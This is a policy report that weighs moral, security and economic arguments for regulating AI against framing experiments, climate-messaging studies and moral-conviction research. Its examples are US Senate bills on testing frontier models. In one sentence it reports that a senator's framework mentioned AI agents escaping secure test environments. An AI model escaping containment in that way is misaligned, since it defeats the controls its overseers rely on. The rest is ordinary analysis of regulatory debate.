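# Moral, Security and Economic Arguments for Regulating AI: Which Lead to Lasting Policy

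## What a policy frame is and what counts as lasting change

A policy frame is the reason someone gives for caring about an issue and acting on it, as distinct from the policy they want. People who want governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) have mostly given three kinds of reason. A moral frame appeals to right and wrong, including duty, rights, dignity, fairness and the protection of people who cannot protect themselves. A security frame points to a threat to the state or its people from enemies, weapons or catastrophe. An economic frame appeals to costs, jobs, prices, growth or competitiveness. Opponents respond with counter-frames. The best known in AI policy is the race argument, which claims that rules at home would let a rival country, usually China, take the lead.

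A frame can change what people think without changing what a legislature does. According to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), a December 2026 Quinnipiac poll found that 91 percent of Americans thought the country should establish safety guardrails for AI. Bills on AI safety were still pending in Congress.

### Problem, cause, judgement, remedy

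Most research on framing starts from a definition by the communication scholar Robert Entman. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) described framing as selecting some parts of a situation and making them more noticeable to promote a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. A frame need not contain all four. In his example, American reporters during the cold war treated a civil war abroad as a problem, traced it to communist rebels, condemned it as atheistic aggression and commended US support for the other side.

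Entman counts the remedy as part of the frame. In arguments about regulation, the remedy is the policy itself, so changing the frame may also change the policy, and then nobody can tell which change moved the audience. It is clearer to hold the policy fixed and use "frame" only for the reasons given for it. A framing effect is then the difference in opinion or behaviour that comes from changing the reasons while the policy stays the same.

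Entman also warned that finding a frame in a speech does not show that it influenced anyone, because listeners bring their own ideas. For example, someone with strong views on civil liberties may reject compulsory AIDS testing even when a pollster mentions only public health.

### Rewording a fact and changing the reason

Researchers use the word "framing" for two different things. One is equivalence framing, in which the wording changes but the facts stay the same. Entman recounts the famous example, an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Subjects chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. The first would save 200 for certain, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent chose the certain option. In a second experiment, Kahneman and Tversky described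 the same options in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 percent chose the certain option, though saving 200 of the 600 people is the same outcome as losing 400.

Emphasis framing changes the reason given for a position. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) gives the example of homelessness, which a politician can discuss in terms of a child's right to safe housing or the cost of emergency shelters. Druckman (2001) gives the example of a Ku Klux Klan rally, which people judge differently when it is presented as a matter of free speech than as one of public safety. Moral, security and economic frames are all emphasis frames. According to Brugman's account of an earlier review, so are about nine in ten of the frames that political communication researchers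 have tested in experiments.

Emphasis frames are the right object for a study of policy, because politicians seldom restate one number in two ways; they choose what to talk about. Some scholars would like to stop studying these frames because each version brings in different considerations, so the effect may not be one of framing at all. They are right that the content differs. Someone who hears that AI could help to build a weapon learns something different from someone who hears that it could replace clerks. We therefore can't treat the results as effects of presentation alone, or expect every change of argument to produce the 50-point swing of the disease experiment. But equivalence frames can also convey different information. A speaker who mentions the two-thirds of voters in favour of a policy, and not the third against it, is hinting at approval.

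### One rule, three justifications

Take a single rule: the developer of an advanced AI model must let outside testers examine it before release.

The moral case is that a company which exposes people to a danger they did not choose owes them a check beforehand, even if the check is expensive. The security case is that hostile states and criminals could use or steal a powerful model, so the government has to know what the model can do before they find out. The economic case is that testing early may cost less than fixing failures after release, because some of the damage falls on people who never bought the product and customers are reluctant to use systems they distrust.

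Sen. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, came close to using moral, security and economic arguments together in one speech in July 2026. In *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026), published by his office, he argues that companies have a responsibility to build in safeguards against child sexual abuse imagery before release, that America must build the most trusted models as well as the best ones, and that hostile actors could steal or repurpose the most advanced systems. He used the responsibility argument to support a bill on abuse imagery, and the argument about hostile actors to support a separate bill on testing frontier models, the most capable AI systems.

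### Sorting by the reason, not the harm

Most of the harms that people fear from AI can appear in moral, security or economic arguments, so the harm is a poor guide to which frame an argument uses. This report instead classifies each argument by the speaker's reason for thinking the harm matters.

Arguments about job loss are usually economic, but some are moral. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether replacing the lost wages in full would satisfy the speaker. If it would, the argument is economic. If the speaker would still object, because work gives people social standing or because employers owe something to the workers they dismiss, the argument is moral.

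Child safety arguments are harder to classify. *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children* (Sen. Adam Schiff's office, 2026) justifies a chatbot bill by citing growing concern that children rely on chatbots for emotional support and companionship. That is closer to a public health argument than to a claim about what companies owe children. A health argument is moral if the speaker appeals to a duty to protect the child, and economic if the speaker appeals to the cost of treatment. Otherwise, it seems better to label it as public health than to fit it into one of the three categories.

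Human extinction can be framed in moral, security or economic terms. A moralist can hold that nobody has the right to risk the lives of others, including people not yet born. In a security argument, extinction is the most extreme catastrophe from which a state must protect its people. An economist can treat it as an enormous loss with some probability, and ask how much it is worth paying to lower that probability.

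A bill's legal definitions also don't establish which frame won it support. Warner's testing bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), covers models that perform well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, national economic security, or public health or safety. A senator could vote for it out of a sense of duty to the public, or to prevent an economic disaster.

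An earlier Senate proposal, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, is a good test because its supporters described the same text in different ways. It would have created a federal office to review advanced models. The sponsors presented it as dealing exclusively with national security in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Sen. Maggie Hassan's office. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), praised it in ARI's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks* as the first comprehensive legislation on existential risk. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* added that it would provide a great deal of security "at little or no cost to innovation".

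Carson had described a larger harm but hardly changed the frame, since a threat to everybody's life is still a threat. The remark about innovation is about economics, but it only answers an objection, and a law's low cost is not a reason to want it. Both statements therefore count as security arguments. Other statements are harder to classify. In ARI's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, Carson backed a later bill as a safeguard for "our national security, our families, and our workforce". National security is a security reason, but families and workers are people who might be harmed, and the listener has to supply the reason.

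### Messenger, tone and content

In real politics, three other things change along with the frame, and each can persuade people. One is the messenger. In September 2026 a coalition wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding safety standards and mandatory, independent audits of AI models. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Institute for Family Studies (ARI, 2026). A senator who found the letter convincing may have been persuaded more by trust in one of these groups than by the argument.

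A frame is also separate from its tone. Sen. Bernie Sanders has declared AI a national emergency, but people can sound as alarmed about layoffs or injustice as about an enemy. Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat so grave that it justifies exceptional measures, and getting an audience to accept this. It combines a security frame with a particular degree of alarm.

Policies described as "mandatory testing" also differ widely in content. The U.S. Senate text of Warner's testing bill would require developers to give a centre at the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release, with fines of at least $100,000 a day for violations. But developers would not have to delay release until the agency finished its tests, according to the law firm King & Spalding's analysis, *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. *The strongest AI bills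 yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes stricter drafts. Under the MONITOR Act, no developer could release an advanced model without approval. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. If voters prefer a moral argument for one of these bills to a security argument for another, they may prefer the policy rather than the argument.

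### From attention to survival

Policy uptake is the process by which a proposal gains attention, becomes law and is enforced. A policy is durable if it stays in force and officials keep enforcing it after governments, budgets or circumstances change. Each of these steps needs a different kind of evidence.

| Step | Evidence that a policy has got there | Easily mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | The issue gains salience: people rank it higher against other issues, and legislators give it time | A burst of news coverage |
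| Opinion | Support for a specific policy, with its costs stated, in more than one survey | Agreement that somebody should do something |
| Enactment | A statute or other binding rule | A bill, a speech or a company's promise |
| Enforcement | Staff, inspections, penalties, changes in what companies do | A law that nobody applies |
| Survival | Continued enforcement after a new government, a budget cut or a court challenge | A law too young for anyone to have attacked it |

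The Quinnipiac figure barely belongs in the second row, because "guardrails" is not a specific policy and mentions no trade-off. By the end of 2026, the federal government had taken many steps on testing that fell short of enacting a law. Executive Order 14409 set up a review of frontier models before release, but *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, describes that review as voluntary. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that leading AI companies had agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31. Such an agreement may change companies' conduct faster than a statute would, but a company can drop it more easily.

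California, New York and Illinois have gone further, enacting laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. A year after California passed its law, SB 53, the state still had consequential choices to make about how to implement it (Ziosi, *Trust but Verify*, 2026). A law that new has had little time to show whether it will last. Congress could also end its effect through preemption, a federal law or order that stops states from making or enforcing their own rules.

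Policies do not always go through these steps in order. Officials can adopt a technical rule that the public never hears about, and a president can issue an order without a vote. Policies that skip steps may be less durable. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, on his first day back in office. Warner's bill still refers to resources under that order.

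### Laws that create their own defenders

A law's survival depends partly on how it changes the politics around it once it is in force, an effect political scientists call policy feedback. A law that pays, protects or employs people gives them a reason to defend it, and often the means to organise. The standard American example is Social Security, whose pensions turned retired people into a constituency that politicians of both parties are reluctant to oppose.

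Some of the AI bills contain possible sources of feedback. Warner's bill would open a government test-bed where operators of critical infrastructure could try new models against their own systems before public release. Companies that came to rely on this would probably resist its repeal. Hashim and colleagues note that the MONITOR Act and a House bill called the FRONTIER Act rely on independent verification organisations, which would then depend on the law for income. Feedback can also weaken a law. If the costs of testing fall on a handful of rich developers while the benefits are spread thinly over everyone else, the developers have the stronger motive to organise.

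These effects come from a law's provisions rather than the arguments made for it, but particular arguments tend to accompany particular provisions. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, summarises a package that pairs the economic argument about workers with a retraining fund, the security argument with a role for government testers, and the argument about abuse imagery with a right for survivors to sue. Each provision would give a different group something to lose if it were repealed. A frame may therefore affect how long a law lasts, even if it persuades nobody, by steering its advocates towards one kind of provision.

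### Why a history cannot isolate the frame

Suppose a law passes soon after its supporters start calling the issue a security threat. The new argument may have won the votes, or something else may have led to both the argument and the law.

Shocks regularly change both the arguments for a policy and the policy itself. Early in 2026 Sen. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, co-sponsored a bill for voluntary testing standards. By October, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), she wanted federal standards, continuous testing and independent audits, and her framework mentioned AI agents escaping from secure test environments. The wave of AI incidents that the coalition letter had cited happened in between, that summer. Someone who read only her statements would see a new argument followed by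 a stronger policy and miss the incidents, which are the most likely cause of both. Institutions also matter, because control of the Senate determines who chairs her committee and which bills it takes up, however their sponsors describe them.

Organised interests can shape the frame before the public sees it. Entman called the frame in a news text "the imprint of power". He noted that before the 1991 Gulf War, American elites tacitly agreed not to argue for a negotiated settlement between Iraq and Kuwait, and news coverage included two remedies, war soon or sanctions with war probably to follow. The narrow frame may have helped keep negotiation out of policy, but the same elites were making the policy.

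Advocates also choose arguments that already suit the moment. Warner is vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) set his package in the context of a re-election campaign in a state arguing about data centres and jobs. Security and economic arguments were the obvious choice for him. If most advocates behave this way, the frames that accompany successful laws will look powerful even when they merely fit a situation in which the law was going to pass anyway.

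Experiments avoid the problem by assigning frames at random, but they usually measure individual opinion, and researchers cannot randomly assign a legislature's reasons. Historical studies rely on weaker evidence. That evidence is more convincing when the same policy met different arguments in otherwise similar places, when votes moved after the argument changed but before any shock, or when private records show what persuaded the deciding members. Failures deserve as much attention as successes, because a single failed bill can show that a security argument is not sufficient. The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act had an exclusively security rationale and sponsors who included Republicans, Democrats and an independent, but it expired at the end of the Congress in which it was introduced. Similarly, a single law that passed without a security argument would show that such an argument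 is not necessary.

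## How far a change of frame moves opinion

In a typical framing experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to groups that read different arguments for the same policy. A control group reads no argument or only a neutral description. Everyone then answers the same questions, such as how strongly they support the policy on a scale from 0 to 100. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in age, party, income and everything else. If the difference between their answers is too large to be due to chance, it must come from the arguments.

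The gap's meaning depends on what the frame is compared with. Researchers can compare it with no argument, the usual argument for the policy, or an argument against it. In the Klan rally example, the gap between people who read about free speech and people who read about public safety combines the effects of two frames that move opinion in opposite directions, so an advocate using one frame would produce only part of that gap.

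### What the average effect amounts to

Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 political framing experiments with 64,083 participants in a meta-analysis, a statistical average across many studies. On average, frames moved attitudes by d = 0.41 and emotions by d = 0.47. The statistic d measures the gap between two groups against the ordinary spread of opinion:

d = (average of the framed group − average of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

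Suppose support for mandatory AI testing averages 50 out of 100 in the comparison group, with a standard deviation of 25, so that about two-thirds of people fall between 25 and 75. An effect of 0.41 is then 0.41 × 25, or about 10 points, and the framed group averages 60. If answers follow a bell curve and everyone above 50 counts as a supporter, the share of supporters rises from half to about two-thirds. The groups still overlap a great deal, so if we compared one random person from each, the one who read the argument would be more favourable only about 61 percent of the time.

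A campaign would welcome a shift of ten points, but Amsalem and Zoizner also found that framing had negligible effects on behaviour and only small effects in more realistic experiments, where participants met competing frames. Both findings matter for legislation because politicians notice people who write letters, donate or change their vote, and they rarely hear only one side of an argument.

### Competition and decay

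The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman designed experiments that included opposing arguments. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), they asked adults and students about two issues, a plan to manage urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. They had other people rate the arguments beforehand to separate strong frames from weak ones. For the growth plan, one strong argument in favour was that it would preserve open space, and one against was that it would make housing more expensive. Participants then read one argument, several on the same side, or a mixture from both sides.

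When participants read two strong opposing arguments, the effects largely cancelled out, and their opinions ended up close to those of people who had read neither. When a strong argument was paired with a weak one, opinion usually moved toward the strong one. An argument's quality mattered more than how often participants saw it. Competition therefore reduced the effect of framing but did not eliminate it. Opponents of AI regulation can answer almost any call for it with the race argument, so an effect of 10 points is roughly what advocates might hope for if their opponents did not respond.

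In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman then separated the arguments in time. One of their issues was the Patriot Act, the surveillance law Congress passed after the September 11 attacks. Supporters defended it as a way to catch terrorists and opponents attacked it as a threat to civil liberties, so the experiment set a security frame against a moral one. When days or weeks passed between the two messages, most people gave more weight to the one they had read last, because the earlier one's effect had faded. People who formed a firm judgement as they read were more likely to keep it.

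The same two arguments can therefore cancel each other out when people read them together, yet the later one can prevail when people read them at different times. Making an argument late may be enough to win a referendum, but it does little for a law that has to survive for twenty years, unless supporters keep repeating the argument or something else sustains their support.

In a real campaign, voters also hear where the parties stand. *Reality Bites* (Bechtel, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey experiment around a bitterly contested Swiss referendum on immigration policy. Voters responded to frames and party cues by moving further towards the position that matched their existing party loyalty, whichever way the frame pointed. This was clearest among poorly informed supporters of the party most identified with the issue. On a question like that, an argument aimed at opponents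 may only remind them which side they are on. AI regulation still had backers in both American parties in 2026, so arguments may sway opinion more there than on Swiss immigration, at least until the parties take opposing sides.

### Four tests on climate policy

Research on climate change offers the best direct comparisons between moral, economic and other reasons for one kind of policy. Badullovich (2020), in *Framing climate change for effective communication*, mapped 274 articles on climate framing. About half of the frames in them were scientific, economic or environmental, and almost half of the studies came from the United States. Four of the direct comparisons are especially useful here because they used different designs and got different results.

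Li and Su (2018), in *Message Framing and Climate Change Communication*, combined published experiments that compared a framed message with a control group. Their abstract lists ten studies and 26 comparisons, but the body of the article lists nine and 27. The overall effect was d = 0.17, or about four points on the 0–100 scale in the example. Of the three frames relevant here, economic messages had the largest effect, at 0.29, followed by moral messages at 0.17. The effect of health messages, at 0.04, was indistinguishable from zero.

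*Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (Bernauer and McGrath, 2016) reports two experiments with 1,664 Americans in total. Participants read a justification for cutting emissions based on reducing climate risks, creating jobs and innovation, building better communities or improving health. The climate-risk argument was the baseline because it was the conventional one. None of the others did better at increasing support for policy or willingness to act personally. Among people who doubted that climate change was serious, some of the estimated effects were negative, but not statistically significant.

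*Positive, global, and health or environment framing bolsters public support* (Dasandi, Graham and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 7,512 adults in China, Germany, India, the UK and the US. It used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a message at once. Each of the 96 possible messages presented climate change as a threat or an opportunity; concerned health, the environment, the economy or migration; referred to the reader personally, the community, the country or the world; and placed the effects now, in 2030 or in 2050. Participants saw five random pairs and, for each, picked the message that would make them more likely to support climate policies. They tended to pick environmental messages in all five countries and health messages in all but Germany. An economic focus made no significant difference in any country, and a focus on migration made people less likely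 to pick a message in all five.

The Behavioural Insights Team, which applies behavioural science to policy, tested seven framings on 8,007 UK adults around COP26, the 2021 UN climate conference in Glasgow. An eighth group saw a briefing about the conference with no framing. The best performers were an environmental message and a "moral liberal" one about preventing harm, protecting the world's poorest and leaving children a better future. They raised people's intention to follow the conference in the news by 11 percentage points and to discuss it with friends or family by 13 to 14. But all seven framings had similar effects on support for climate policies and willingness to take personal action, of only 2 to 3 points.

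| Test | Compared with | Moral | Economic | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Su | A control group | Small effect | Small to medium effect | No clear effect |
| Bernauer and McGrath | The climate-risk argument | Not tested | No better | No better |
| Dasandi and colleagues | The other messages in the experiment | Not tested | About average | Above average in four of five countries |
| Behavioural Insights Team, policy support and personal action | No framing | 2–3 points | 2–3 points | 2–3 points |

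### Why the tests disagree about health and the economy

Li and Su's meta-analysis found that economic arguments worked and health arguments did not, while the five-country experiment by Dasandi and colleagues found the reverse. Most of this apparent conflict comes from differences in what the two studies measured.

Dasandi and colleagues had no control group. Participants had to choose one message from every pair, so the average message won exactly half the time, and a theme could only do well at the expense of the others. If people chose migration messages 44 percent of the time, for example, the other three themes would have to average 52 percent, even if people liked none of them. "No effect" for the economic theme therefore means that people chose it about as often as the average message. An economic argument could still be better than no argument, which is the comparison Li and Su made,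 so both results can be true.

The estimates are too imprecise to rank the frames. The finding against health is weaker than it looks because it rests on a single comparison of 647 people, from a study of what citizen scientists intended to do about climate change. The top of its margin of error is 0.19, which is higher than the estimate for moral messages. The estimate for economic messages comes from four comparisons, three of them with 72 people or fewer, and its margin of error runs from 0.04 to 0.54, or about 1 to 14 points on the example scale.

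The studies also measured different outcomes. Li and Su combined concern about climate change, plans to change one's own behaviour and support for policy into a single measure. Dasandi and colleagues asked people which message would persuade them, and acknowledge that this measures how persuasive a message seems rather than whether it changed anyone's mind. The choice of outcome mattered in the British trial, where the moral liberal argument was among the best of the seven at raising interest in the conference, but the results for policy support gave little reason to choose between them. A moral argument might well get an issue more attention without winning more support for a particular law.

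Dasandi and colleagues collected their data in October 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, when people may have been thinking about health more than usual. The US results also differed from the average among the quarter of Americans who were unconcerned about climate change. In this group, economic messages increased the likelihood of support and environmental ones reduced it. The researchers suggest that economic arguments may win over some people while reminding others of what climate policies cost. The same could happen with AI, because an advocate who says that testing will save money in the long run also prompts the audience to think about money.

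The British results do not clearly match the American split. The environmental message had its largest effect on interest in COP26 among the least engaged groups, including the "Backbone Conservatives" segment, even though another message appealed to conservative values. Moral reframing, or arguing from the audience's values, has had better results in other experiments. Comparing many small groups will produce some differences by chance, so an advocate should want to see a subgroup result more than once before basing a campaign on it.

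Publication bias probably inflates the older estimates, because journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect, and Li and Su included only journal articles. The bias is worst for small studies. With 20 people in each group, a difference has to reach about 16 points on the example scale to be statistically significant, so small experiments published for their positive results almost always show large effects. Bernauer and McGrath suspected that many null results had gone unpublished. Their own null result doesn't rule out a difference of two or three points, because 1,664 people divided between two experiments and several arguments are too few to detect one reliably.

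None of these climate tests isolated a security frame. Li and Su grouped messages about national security with messages about local damage, under "geographical identity". Dasandi and colleagues did not include security among their themes. The British researchers mentioned energy independence only in their message for moral conservatives, alongside rural livelihoods and the purity of the landscape. An experiment in six countries has tested an energy-security argument separately, but the best-known climate comparisons provide almost no evidence of how a security frame would perform against a moral or economic one.

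### Larger tests and smaller effects

Newer research deals with some of these problems by testing many messages on one large sample. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, tested the ten most-cited messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans. The journal had accepted their plan in August 2023, before the results existed, so it could not reject the study for finding no effect. Six of the ten messages shifted several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points. The effects varied little by party. No message increased donations to environmental causes, consistent with the negligible effects on behaviour in the broader political literature.

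A combined analysis of American experiments, *Insights from 76 Climate Persuasion Tests* by Rolfe-Redding, Rode and Benedict, points the same way. The average message changed the mind of about one person in 43, or 2.3 percent. Messages were better at changing beliefs, such as whether climate change is happening, than attitudes to policies such as carbon regulation. Li and Su found the opposite, that messages moved policy support but not concern. But their estimate for policy support came from nine comparisons and had a margin of error from 0.04 to 0.61, so the larger analysis deserves more trust.

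*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested how 17 approaches affected public, political and financial advocacy on climate change among 31,324 US residents. A legislator is more likely to notice advocacy than an answer on a scale. The approaches used short exercises that demanded more than reading an argument, and one involved writing about patriotic reasons to protect the environment. The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) reports that positive messages did most to encourage collective action. That is useful for anyone organising supporters, but few voters would do a writing exercise because a senator changed her argument.

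An advocate should therefore expect a single written message on a familiar issue to gain perhaps two or three points. That is far below the 10 points implied by the general meta-analysis, probably in part because people have heard about climate change for decades. Bernauer and McGrath argue that participants arrive "pre-treated" by years of claims and counterclaims, and that framing should work better on people who know little about an issue or have mixed feelings about it. If they are right, arguments about AI moved opinion more when few people had thought about the subject, and will move it less as the debate becomes familiar. Advocates can still do better than the average. Rolfe-Redding and colleagues point out that the experiments they reviewed used one-off messages, often plain text, and that repetition or a long personal conversation can have more effect.

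### From a survey answer to a vote in a legislature

If a better argument raised support for mandatory AI testing from 70 to 73 percent, it would probably change nothing in a legislature, because a member willing to ignore 70 percent of the public can also ignore 73 percent. The same three-point gain could decide a referendum that stood at 49 percent. Almost everyone Quinnipiac polled already wanted AI guardrails, so a new frame can convert few people to that general position. It has more room to raise support for specific bills with stated costs, and to raise the issue's salience. Salience matters because legislators can safely neglect an issue that nearly everyone agrees on but few people vote on.

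Public opinion can affect how legislators vote when they know what it is. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed voters in New Mexico about a spending proposal and sent the results for their own districts to a randomly chosen half of the state legislators they studied. Those who received the results were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. But they were responding to a whole district's opinion, and the effect of one argument on a survey answer is much smaller than that.

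There is less evidence on whether legislators themselves respond to frames, and much of it concerns equivalence framing. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians' attitude to risk depended strongly on how the researchers worded the choice, and they were generally at least as prone to common errors of judgement as other people. But the study did not examine whether a senator unmoved by a moral argument for AI testing would vote for it on national security grounds.

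A change of frame may move a senator less than a survey participant, because senators have usually heard the main arguments from staff and lobbyists who disagree with one another, and they have to consider their party leaders. But there are few senators, and a bill can depend on one of them. An argument that moves the public by an average of two points may leave most committee members unmoved and still persuade the chair, or give a chair who privately favours the bill a reason that is safe to state in public.

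## How moral frames persuade and harden positions

Two people can both rate their support for mandatory AI testing at 80 out of 100 but differ in their willingness to compromise. One thinks testing is a sensible precaution and would accept a weaker rule in return for something else she wants. The other thinks it is wrong to release an untested system and would see the weaker rule as a betrayal. Most framing experiments can't detect this difference. A moral argument might therefore matter even if it doesn't change the level of support, by turning pragmatic supporters into committed ones.

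### Moral conviction and strong preference

Psychologists call the committed supporter's attitude a moral conviction. In *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*, Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021) define it as the belief that an attitude reflects one's core sense of right and wrong. They contrast it with preferences, which are matters of taste, and conventions, which depend on a group's rules. For example, Americans think driving on the left is wrong in the United States but not in Britain, while someone with a moral conviction against torture thinks torture is wrong in both countries.

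A moral conviction differs from a strong preference. A homeowner may care enormously about stopping a new road without thinking its supporters are doing wrong. Researchers therefore ask people how far a view reflects their core moral beliefs, instead of how important it is to them or how certain they are. A combined analysis of 21 issues, summarised by Skitka and colleagues, found that people with stronger moral convictions were more likely to regard their position as an objective fact (a correlation of 0.50) and as valid everywhere (0.44).

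People with moral convictions about an issue are less willing to let an authority settle it. In 2006 the US Supreme Court upheld the power of states to decide whether to legalise physician-assisted suicide. The strength of people's moral convictions on the subject was a better predictor of whether they accepted the ruling than their earlier view of the Court's legitimacy. Opponents with strong moral convictions thought the decision unfair even if they had respected the Court beforehand. In another study, after reading about a legal decision that violated their convictions, participants were more likely to steal a pen the researchers had handed out than after reading about one that matched their convictions.

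### Arguing from the audience's values

An advocate making a moral argument has to choose which values to appeal to. Moral foundations theory lists five kinds of moral concern: care for people who suffer, fairness, loyalty to the group, respect for authority, and purity. American liberals tend to put more weight than conservatives on care and fairness, and less on loyalty, authority, and purity. Moral reframing means arguing for a policy by appealing to the values of its usual opponents.

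People rarely appeal to their opponents' moral values without prompting. In *From Gulf to Bridge*, Feinberg and Willer (2015) asked 93 liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would persuade conservatives, and offered the successful ones a chance to win $50. Seventy-four percent appealed to liberal values and only 9 percent to conservative ones, while 34 percent contradicted conservative values. Of the 84 conservatives asked to persuade liberals that English should be the official language, 70 percent used conservative values and 8 percent liberal ones.

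In four further experiments, each with 258 to 306 participants, Feinberg and Willer wrote the reframed arguments themselves and measured support on a 1-to-5 scale.

| Policy | Reframed argument | Target audience | Gain in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Affordable Care Act | Purity: uninsured people mean more infection and disease | Conservatives | 0.38 more than a fairness argument |
| High military spending | Fairness: the military helps poor people to gain equal standing | Liberals | 0.52 more than a loyalty and authority argument |
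| Same-sex marriage | Loyalty: same-sex couples are proud and patriotic Americans | Conservatives | 0.58 more than a fairness argument, 0.52 more than a neutral text |
| English as the official language | Fairness: immigrants would find better jobs and face less discrimination | Liberals | 0.42 more than a neutral text |

These gains are equivalent to about 10 to 15 points on a 0–100 scale, several times the effect of a typical climate message. But the estimates are imprecise, and the gain over the neutral text on same-sex marriage could plausibly have been anything from almost nothing to 25 points. The "conservatives" were also not very conservative. The researchers estimated the effect for someone one standard deviation to the right of the average participant. Because the samples leaned left, that person was less than one step to the right of "moderate" on a seven-step scale in these two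 experiments.

Reframing can also weaken enthusiasm among an advocate's allies. Liberals supported same-sex marriage 0.44 less after reading the loyalty argument than after reading the fairness one, though neither group differed clearly from liberals who had read a neutral text. Some advocates would also rather not use the reframed argument. When Feinberg and Willer showed people both versions, 64 percent of liberals and 85 percent of conservatives recognised that the reframed one would persuade their opponents better, but a fifth of those liberals still said they would not send it. One possible reason is that the health care text described uninsured Americans as unclean.

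### Weaker results in later tests

*Green and Good?* (2024) tested moral reframing on climate change in a preregistered study of 715 American adults. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their moral values, then read either a plain statement that humans are changing the climate or the same statement followed by an argument based on one of the five moral foundations. Matching the argument to participants' values did not increase their support for climate policies. Their values accounted for about 29 percent of the variation in policy support, while the message accounted for less than 1 percent.

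Participants who cared little about group loyalty rated the loyalty message as less effective than the plain statement, and the same was true of the care message among those who put little weight on care. Even participants who held these values rated the matching messages only about as highly as the plain statement. However, the researchers added perceived effectiveness to their outcomes after registering their plan, and they tested 25 interactions between messages and values, so the lower ratings may be a chance finding.

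*Green and Good?* suggests that earlier experiments succeeded because they combined several moral foundations in one message. That can't explain the results of Feinberg and Willer, who mostly used one foundation at a time. A more likely reason is that their texts were about three times as long. Climate change was also a very familiar subject by the 2020s, and most participants in *Green and Good?* already supported the policies. Moral reframing probably works in some cases, but an advocate should not count on gains of 10 points from a paragraph about patriotism.

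The audience also has to believe the argument. In *Framing Climate Change Impacts as Moral Violations*, Huang, Yang and Chu (2022) showed short messages about the harms of climate change to 169 students and 206 online participants. Both groups found messages about care and fairness, such as those on health and global inequality, more credible than messages about national security, God's creation or contaminated water. People who found their message credible also supported climate policies more strongly, but which kind of message they read had almost no correlation with their support (−0.06 among the students and −0.01 among the online participants). People who already favour climate policy may find climate warnings easier to believe, which would explain the link between credibility and support.

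### Equal persuasion, different conviction

The best evidence that moral arguments change how people hold an opinion comes from experiments on data technologies. In *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022) tried to turn Americans against crime-surveillance technology in one experiment (2,151 participants) and against hiring algorithms in two others (1,590 and 1,015 participants). Some participants read moral arguments about harm, violated liberty or unfair bias, others read that the technology was expensive and inefficient, and a control group read only a neutral description.

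Moral and practical arguments were about equally persuasive. They reduced support for the technology by 0.42 to 0.78 standard deviations relative to the control group, or about 10 to 20 points assuming the standard deviation of 25 from the earlier example. These effects are large, perhaps because few participants had firm opinions about hiring algorithms and the messages gave real examples of the technology's drawbacks.

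Moral arguments raised moral conviction by 0.16 to 0.55 standard deviations, while practical arguments lowered it by 0.10 to 0.20, although the smallest of these reductions could have been due to chance. Anger and disgust may explain the increase, and thinking about financial cost may explain the decrease. An economic case for regulating AI could therefore win as many supporters as a moral case but leave them less committed.

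Kodapanakkal and colleagues did not test a message that combined moral and practical arguments, which is what most politicians use. They also did not test a security frame. Their harm-based message about surveillance warned of misuse and damage, as a security argument might, but did not mention an enemy or a threat to the state.

### Refusing to bargain

In the last of these experiments, participants also played a bargaining game for money against someone who took the opposite view of hiring algorithms. Both players chose from six policies, ranging from full use of the algorithm to none, and they reached a deal only if they picked the same one. The opponent earned more from a policy closer to their own position. Participants who had read the moral arguments conceded 0.16 standard deviations less than the control group. Those who had read the practical arguments conceded about as much as the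 control group.

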